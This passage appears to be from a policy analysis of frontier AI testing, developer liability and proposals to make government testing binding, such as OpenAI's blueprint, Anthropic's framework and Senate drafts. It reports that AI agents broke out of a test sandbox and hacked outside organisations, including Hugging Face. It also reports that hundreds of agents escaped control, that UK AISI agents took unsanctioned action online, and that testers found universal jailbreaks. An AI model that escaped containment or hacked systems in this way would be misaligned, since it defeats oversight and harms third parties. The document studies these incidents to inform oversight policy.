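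The fines may matter less than the court orders California wants. The state seeks $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000. If it instead counted each misled customer, and there were a million of them, each would owe $2.5 billion. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would bind the company however the court counted violations, and would be much closer to a compulsory mitigation than anything in the testing agreements.

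### A government warning as evidence

The state bases its claim of foreseeability largely on what OpenAI knew and said. A written warning from CAISI or UK AISI could be better evidence, because it would show who was warned and when, and would come from experts with no money at stake. Developers are likely to argue that a criminal's decision to misuse the model was the real cause of the harm, but a tester's earlier warning of the same misuse could make that defence less convincing.

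To support a negligence claim, a warning would have to match the harm that followed. UK AISI predicted that further testing of GPT-5.6 would reveal additional universal jailbreaks similar to those it had already found. If a hacker later used one, a victim could cite that prediction. OpenAI could reply that every frontier model has jailbreaks, so a general forecast can't make every release negligent. OpenAI would find it much harder to dismiss a report of a specific weakness that it had not fixed.

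State officials made a similar argument soon after the break-in. In a letter of 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and other state attorneys general told OpenAI that earlier warning signs had put it on notice of the risks. Alabama's attorney general, who was part of that group, then subpoenaed OpenAI (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

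Getting a federal finding into court could be difficult. A private promise of confidentiality doesn't normally defeat a subpoena, but the government can refuse to release classified material and can limit what its employees may testify about, so a victim might know that the NSA had tested a model but never learn the result.

Liability may also discourage testing. If a warning can make a company lose a lawsuit, its lawyers may prefer that nobody look for problems, or that testers report them without leaving a written record. But a company that avoids a test its competitors accept may look careless too. Ropes & Gray notes that voluntary schemes with broad participation tend to become standards of care, which courts use to judge whether someone acted reasonably. The law firm Pillsbury advises developers to keep clear records of their assessments, mitigations and release approvals. Whether those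 records help or hurt a company would depend on whether it acted on its findings.

### A passed test as a defence

A developer that submitted its model for testing, fixed the problems testers found and had them check the fixes would have good evidence that it took care, but it would be unlikely to have immunity from liability. American courts generally treat compliance with a safety rule as evidence of care that a jury can weigh against other evidence, and a voluntary test carries less authority than a rule.

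Medical device cases show when government review might protect a company from lawsuits. In 1996 the Supreme Court let a patient sue over a pacemaker that regulators had cleared because it resembled an older product. In 2008 the Court blocked many claims over a catheter that had gone through full safety approval. CAISI doesn't approve models, and Executive Order 14409 doesn't authorise compulsory clearance, so a CAISI test is much more like the pacemaker's clearance than the catheter's approval.

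The passing result would also have to apply to the version that failed. OpenAI could show that it had responded to UK AISI's jailbreak, but not that the institute had confirmed the repair, because the institute couldn't verify GPT-5.5's final safeguards.

In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat developers as complying with state requirements if they signed a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency or joined a similar framework, such as the EU's code of practice. Signing alone would have been enough, whatever the tests found. But the final SB 53 lets California accept federal rules or guidance as a substitute only for its incident reporting requirements, and only if they are at least as strict.

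### The European Commission's inquiry

The Commission may test the limits of its new powers on the same break-in. In October its AI Office was investigating how OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents came to hack other organisations, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). By 6 December the Commission was assessing the companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

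Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies. It exempts research and testing on models before they go on the market, and the break-in happened during an internal evaluation. The exemption fits OpenAI's unreleased model better than it fits GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part and had its public release that July. But the exemption might cover Sol too, because OpenAI was running it with its filters off, in a set-up no customer could buy.

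If the exemption covers the whole episode, the regulator with the clearest power to order mitigations can't use that power while developers remove safeguards and test what their models can do. If the exemption is narrower, companies will have to consider European law when they plan experiments in California.

### Whether companies keep their promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues turned the eight voluntary commitments from 2023 into a detailed scoring guide and used it to measure 16 companies' compliance, based on their public disclosures. The average score was just over 50%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and many others scored far lower. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

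These scores measure public evidence of compliance, so a company with excellent security gets a zero if it publishes nothing about it, and a company that publishes a great deal may score well without being safer. The average also combines frontier developers with companies that mainly use or supply AI for other purposes. OpenAI ranked first in 2025 but lost control of hundreds of agents a year later.

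Promises about reporting are easier to check. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a model card, its equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. In August, 60 British legislators accused the company of breaking a promise from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where developers had agreed to report on their safety tests and explain any role that governments played in them. Google had described the first release as experimental and said it was keeping its commitments. The episode shows that a company can delay a promised report by relying on its own definition of a release, though it isn't evidence that Google skipped safety tests.

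More recent evidence suggests that companies also weaken their promises. In its latest AI Safety Index, described by KQED in July 2026, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels. A company that loosens a promise could improve its compliance score while taking more risk. Any audit that checks a company against its own standards has the same weakness, including the future audits in Illinois.

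### Whether reputation is enough

Supporters of voluntary testing argue that developers already have strong reasons to act on findings. A serious failure would drive away customers and invite regulation, and developers can repair a model faster than a legislature can write a rule. Parts of the record support this. Although no law required either company to act, OpenAI fixed the flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, and Anthropic rebuilt part of its safeguards after government testers broke them.

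Both companies wanted those problems fixed, however, and both publicised the repairs. It is harder to hold a company answerable when a mitigation is expensive, would delay a launch, and is unknown to outsiders. Refusing it can't hurt the company's reputation if the refusal stays secret, and CAISI doesn't publish its findings on the American models it tests before release. OpenAI's disclosure of 27 incidents out of more than 80 suggests that even a relatively open company leaves a lot out.

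Reputational damage can also fall on the wrong company. When KQED reported on the break-in in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures. The others may have had no such failures, or may not have disclosed them. California's suit gives every developer a new reason to tighten its controls, but also to write less about what goes wrong.

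The threat of regulation seems to work better when companies believe it. OpenAI asked for a stricter SB 53 a month after the break-in, while states were investigating the company. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter rules could protect established firms by raising costs for smaller competitors, and that the protections might also be necessary. A self-interested proposal can still be good, but the self-interest suggests that companies will volunteer for the rules that burden them least.

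*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies should design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and that governments should gain the means to check what companies claim. It describes SB 53 as a first step and calls for better evaluation and fuller reporting of serious incidents. Voluntary promises have produced real repairs, but outsiders mostly learn about those repairs from the companies that made the promises, which supports the paper's emphasis on checking.

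### Who holds the testers to account

Testers' mistakes can matter as much as a developer's. They may miss a dangerous ability, raise a false alarm that keeps a useful model from defenders, leak a company's secrets or lose control of a test. UK AISI lost control of some of its tests in July 2026, when its agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet. The harm was far smaller than at Hugging Face. UK AISI had given its models internet access, while OpenAI's models had to break out of a sandbox to get it. Both UK AISI and OpenAI had switched off safety filters for their tests.

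In Britain, the institute answers to a minister, who answers to Parliament. Select committees can question its directors, and the National Audit Office can examine whether the department that runs it spends money well. In the United States, Congress sets CAISI's budget and can call its officials to hearings, while the Government Accountability Office and the Commerce Department's inspector general can investigate it. Members of Congress have written repeatedly to the administration about testing, but it doesn't have to answer their letters. A committee can compel an answer by subpoena, but normally only with the support of its majority.

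Auditors would need more than the accounts to judge whether the tests are any good. They could compare findings with what attackers later did, check how quickly testers told developers about weaknesses, and count how many recommendations developers declined. Neither government publishes that last figure, though either could do so without naming a company or describing a jailbreak, and it would give Congress its first direct measure of whether voluntary mitigations work.

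Courts can do less. Protect Democracy's lawsuit may force agencies to release documents about the testing framework, but a judge in a records case can't decide whether a test was done competently. A developer harmed by a false alarm could challenge a formal order, as Anthropic's customer Legion did. Challenging an informal request would be much harder, because the government could reply that the developer had been free to refuse.

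## Proposals to make testing and mitigations binding

A developer can refuse a mitigation without telling the public. The mildest proposals would make tests and refusals public, and the strongest would let officials or a court stop a release. None had become law by early December 2026.

### Publishing tests and results

Some reforms would bind officials without adding obligations for developers. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu would keep the voluntary scheme of Executive Order 14409 but objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold for covered models and decides which models cross it, with no outside check. Liu would have the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and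 their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu would also have NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does.

Jake Taylor, who helped set up the federal AI safety effort at NIST in 2023, proposed in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that CAISI publish a set of standard evaluations alongside the classified ones. The first would cover biological defence, child safety and tracing the origin of AI-made material. Federal agencies could then refuse to buy a system without evidence from these tests. NIST has validated encryption products in a similar way since 1995, and Taylor credits that scheme with creating a market for trustworthy ones.

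Publishing a test shows attackers what to avoid. Taylor replies that the algorithms protecting federal systems are also public, and that people trust them for that reason. This argument supports publishing test methods more strongly than publishing the questions. An encryption algorithm stays secure after publication because its key is secret, but a test question loses its value once it is public.

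The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require some disclosure nationwide. It has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and the House sent it to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), a sponsor, frontier developers would have to publish a report on each new model's capabilities, restrictions and risk assessments by the time they deploy it. Penalties would be up to $1 million per violation per day, and the government would license independent organisations to verify the work of the largest developers. Developers could redact their reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security, which might let them hide an embarrassing result.

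### A written answer to each finding

A stricter rule would require the developer to respond to every finding by describing its fix or explaining why it won't make one. England and Wales have a similar rule for preventable deaths. A coroner who sees a risk of further deaths writes to the company or public body that could reduce it, and the recipient has 56 days to say what it will do or why it will do nothing.

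The closest AI proposal is a clause in OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law. Under the clause, developers would publicly disclose what a government evaluation found and how they responded. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reviews the blueprint provision by provision.

The wording of such a duty matters. If testers report nine weaknesses and the developer repairs eight, it can truthfully announce that it made several improvements after government testing, without mentioning the ninth. Requiring it to answer a numbered list of the weaknesses would prevent that omission. The public version could give only the severity of each weakness and whether the developer fixed it, while CAISI or a congressional committee kept the full text, including how each attack works.

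### Compulsory tests, with release left to the developer

OpenAI's blueprint would also make testing compulsory for the most capable models, once CAISI has the staff and equipment. CAISI would examine a model's abilities and safeguards and recommend mitigations, but could not approve or block the release. It would have to finish by a deadline set in law. If it missed the deadline for lack of people or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

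Khan's main criticism is that this makes the rule weakest when CAISI is busiest. She suggests that a missed deadline should instead give CAISI a limited extension. She also points out that disclosure and liability, the two pressures left on a developer that ignores a warning, can't undo a catastrophe. Even so, under the blueprint a developer could no longer skip the test or keep quiet about the result.

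Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a broader framework in October. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), NIST would set standards for frontier models, government and private testers would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would check compliance. An aide said national security experts might be suited to weapons tests, and private testers to tests of whether AI agents deceive their operators. Cantwell has not decided on the penalties, so it isn't clear whether a developer could release a model that failed.

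A week later, Cantwell and Republican senator Mike Rounds urged the administration to mandate safety standards and independent testing, according to *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026). Cantwell had earlier co-sponsored a much milder bill that would give CAISI a basis in law and have it write voluntary testing standards.

Another proposal, from the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), is to set federal minimum standards for the frameworks that developers write for themselves. This would address a weakness of the state laws, which mostly hold a company to its own promises.

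### A power to block release

In July, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a plan for a testing scheme that would start as voluntary and later become mandatory. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that American brokers pay for and that polices them under the supervision of a federal regulator. AI developers would fund a similar body and let it test their models for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, explain that developers would have to take part to release a model in the United States once the process had proved effective. They also cite a Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's involvement.

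Accounts of the plan differ on how long before release developers would share their models. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports "up to 30 days", while Fortune (2026) reports "at least 30 days". The first version would set no minimum, a weakness it would share with the executive order.

On 10 June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a power to block dangerous models. Two days later, the government suspended two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) sets out the details of the proposal. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Each developer would have to engage an outside evaluator, who would see the unredacted risk reports and could publish disagreements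 with them.

The framework then offers lawmakers a range of options for enforcement. In the most developed one, a government agency could act on four grounds:

- The developer did not complete or publish a required report or evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The risk assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe from the developer's models "as deployed", even with safeguards.

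The agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer corrects the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court for any of these and forbid it from acting on its own opinion of the risk. Read literally, the fourth ground suits recalling a model or blocking the next one better than blocking a pending launch.

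A draft Senate bill would give officials a more direct power, to block certain models they judged unsafe, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Developers could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and it would override state AI laws. The Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating it with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. As of September, they had published no text and still disagreed about who should run the tests.

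A House bill from Representative Ted Lieu would allow the Department of Homeland Security to order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

### A weakness found ten days before launch

Suppose a government tester finds a universal jailbreak for a new model's cyber safeguards ten days before launch, and the developer needs two weeks to fix the safeguards and have them retested. Today, the tester would tell the developer, who could delay the launch, limit it or go ahead. The proposals below would change that outcome.

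| Design | Who must be told | Who decides on release | Time allowed | What the developer can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public standard tests (Taylor) | The public, if one of the tests covers the weakness | The developer | No limit | Nothing, apart from losing a federal contract |
| Written answer to each finding | The tester, and the public if answers are published | The developer | Whatever the law sets | Nothing, because nobody gives an order |
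| OpenAI's blueprint | The developer, then the public | The developer | A legal deadline of unstated length | Nothing, because CAISI only recommends |
| Hassabis's body, once compulsory | The body and the developer | Probably the body | About 30 days for the whole test | Not specified |
| Anthropic's court option | The agency, through the required reports | The developer, until a court acts | Fast-tracked, with no stated number of days | The remedy, through quick court review |
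| Senate draft | Not settled | The government | Not settled | The block, in federal court |

Liu's plan isn't in the table because it would barely affect this case. Liu's assessors would help decide whether the model's abilities make it a covered model, but this finding is about the model's safeguards.

Only the last three designs could stop the launch against the developer's wishes. Having to answer might still change the developer's mind, but only if the answer is due before release. Under the coroners' 56-day limit, the public could be using the model for more than six weeks before the developer gave its answer.

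The court option and the Senate draft differ mainly in whether the agency or the developer has to go to court quickly. If the agency must sue to block a release, the model will come out with the jailbreak unless the judge rules in time. If the government can block the release first and the developer must sue, a slow ruling may keep a safe model unused because of a tester's mistake. For imminent dangers, Anthropic's framework suggests a compromise in which a temporary order takes effect immediately and lapses after a set period unless a court upholds it.

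When a repair would take two weeks, a regulator also needs options besides approving or blocking the release. The developer could launch the model on time with its hacking abilities blocked, or give vetted defenders access first, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. A law that let officials require this kind of partial launch would be much less burdensome than a ban.

### Britain's bill and the Manchester Compact

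Labour promised before the 2024 election to put binding rules on the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but Britain still has no such law. In September 2026, a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

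Burnham wants to pursue those principles through the G20 group of large economies, which Britain chairs in 2027. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced the plan on 30 November 2026 in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*. The proposed Manchester Compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

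G20 declarations aren't legally binding, so the compact alone probably wouldn't stop the launch in the example, or even oblige the developer to tell anyone about it. It could still make independent checks normal in countries whose companies now face none. The drawback of waiting for it is that UK AISI will meanwhile keep relying on companies for access. But Britain has reason to be careful about acting alone, because the leading developers are mostly American, and a company that disliked a British test could delay its British launch or stop sharing unreleased models.

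### The case for compulsion and the case for staying voluntary

Supporters of binding rules argue that a voluntary system penalises caution, because a developer that accepts an expensive mitigation may lose customers to a rival that refuses it. A rule that covers every developer removes that penalty. It also applies before harm occurs, while a lawsuit normally comes afterwards. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Amodei as arguing that the evidence of AI's power and risks had become "undeniable".

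The events of June 2026 gave rise to a different argument, that the government already compels companies and does it badly. After the Fable 5 suspension, Rozenshtein wrote that if Washington is going to switch models on and off, Congress should set meaningful standards and a defined process. ARI goes further and describes the administration as "regularly preventing" releases on unspecified criteria. The public record shows one suspension and one restricted preview, which is too few to support "regularly" but enough to support the point about missing criteria.

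The administration defends voluntary testing first as a way to protect America's lead in AI. Vice President JD Vance warned at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. Officials think delays would help China and keep useful tools from American companies, hospitals and soldiers. In their view, the government can learn what it needs through cooperation and keep its other powers for an emergency.

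Voluntary arrangements can also change quickly. CAISI and a developer can agree on a new test in a week, whereas a test written into law may be obsolete before the first inspection. Khan, who does not oppose regulation, points out that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later officials still had not settled on a definition of a reportable incident. Terms such as "severe risk" and "loss of control" may be harder to define. Nguyen and colleagues, who want a standards body, acknowledge that there is no settled science of testing frontier models. A compulsory pass mark might therefore give the public more confidence than the tests justify.

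Binding rules may also make companies less cooperative. UK AISI got prototypes, internal guidance and weekly meetings from OpenAI because both sides wanted the work to succeed. A company that must comply may hand over only what the law lists. Many in the industry would also rather punish harmful uses than regulate how companies build models. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz made this argument against SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Punishing harmful uses works fairly well for crimes by users, but it doesn't deal with an agent that breaks into a company during a test, because there is no criminal user to punish.

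Industry is not united behind voluntary testing. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei, Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman all want outsiders to test frontier models before release, and that officials privately admit a completely hands-off approach is untenable. It also described all three as wanting bodies that can limit access to dangerous systems, but this overlooks a difference among them, since OpenAI's blueprint denies CAISI the power to block.

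CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study of state and foreign rules, found that the strictest state bills failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. The November 2026 elections may have changed which bills are likely to pass. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) describes the result as a Democratic wave and expects more oversight from Congress.

### Objections to compulsory testing

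Defenders can't use a model while it waits for approval. The usual proposals for reducing this problem are to give vetted defenders access during the test, set a short deadline for it and exempt small updates. OpenAI's blueprint would set thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation. These measures would solve most of the problem for large organisations, but less of it for small ones and volunteers.

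Strict rules can protect large firms that can afford to comply. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) expected critics to make this charge against Amodei's plan. Revenue thresholds partly address the problem by exempting small companies, although a company that grows past the threshold would face all the requirements at once. A subtler risk of capture arises when developers help write the tests. Khan argues that whoever defines a benchmark decides what counts as dangerous, and wants the public body to have final authorship.

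This objection applies more strongly to Hassabis's plan because the industry would fund the body. Nguyen and colleagues compare this arrangement to the credit-rating agencies, whose customers paid for their own ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. They would let companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for writing the standards. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central organisation to accredit and fund evaluators, so that developers don't choose and pay their own evaluators.

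An official who can block a release can use that power for political favouritism, punishing a critic or helping a friend. Amodei wanted safeguards against this, and Anthropic's framework would hold models with equivalent abilities to the same standard. Supporters also reply that informal pressure is worse because companies can't appeal it. That is partly persuasive, but officials with a formal power could still investigate one company eagerly and another slowly, and a judge can check the cases they bring more easily than the ones they drop.

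**Theft of models.** Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every leading model would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Testers can reduce the danger by using the model remotely on the developer's computers, so they never hold the weights. They would still hold a list of every model's unfixed weaknesses, which might be nearly as valuable to an attacker. Anthropic's framework would require evaluators to match their security to their level of access.

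Most people who can test frontier models well work for the companies that build them. Khan notes that there are almost no qualified private auditors, but that government staff could do the work themselves because there are only about five frontier developers. Paying their salaries would be the hard part. A June draft bill by two of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, roughly seven times its present budget. Nguyen and colleagues suggest scholarships in return for public service, which would help in a few years but not in 2027. The shortage is a good reason to phase a law in rather than never pass one, since a legal duty would itself create demand for testers.

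Binding rules could lead developers to share less. Lawsuits already give them a reason to write less down, and penalties based on test results would give them another. WilmerHale already advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that these match what they tell Congress and regulators. Nguyen and colleagues would tie model access and several years of funding together so that a company can't quietly withdraw either. A law can compel access to the model, but it can't make engineers volunteer concerns that nobody asked about.

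An AI law could protect a developer that reports a weakness promptly and repairs it, while keeping penalties for one that conceals it. Aviation offers a partial precedent, since American pilots who report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential NASA program can usually avoid a penalty.

### The comparison with aircraft

Amodei compared the power he wants governments to have with their power to ground unsafe aircraft, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block ‘dangerous’* (2026). In the United States, a new airliner can't carry passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design, which usually takes years. The manufacturer must show that the design meets published standards, and the FAA can ground the aircraft later if it turns out to be dangerous.

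The comparison with aircraft certification supports some features of the proposals, because aircraft makers know the standards in advance and the same rules apply to all of them. It also illustrates the risk of regulatory capture. The FAA had delegated much of the safety work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees before two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

Aviation's safety standard can't yet be applied to AI models because their risk can't be measured in the same way. Regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take about three billion hours without such a failure. Engineers instead calculate the risk from the known failure rates of parts and how those parts fit together. Nobody can yet make this calculation for an AI model, whose behaviour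 comes from billions of numbers set in training.

Unlike airliners, AI models also face millions of people searching for prompts that make them fail. Airliner designs change slowly, but AI developers update models within weeks and can change a safeguard overnight, so certifying one version gives little assurance about the next. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single version.

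Unlike an aircraft in a hangar, an AI model can also cause harm before it is released. A check before sale is early enough to protect an aircraft's passengers, but a law that applied only at release would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during testing.
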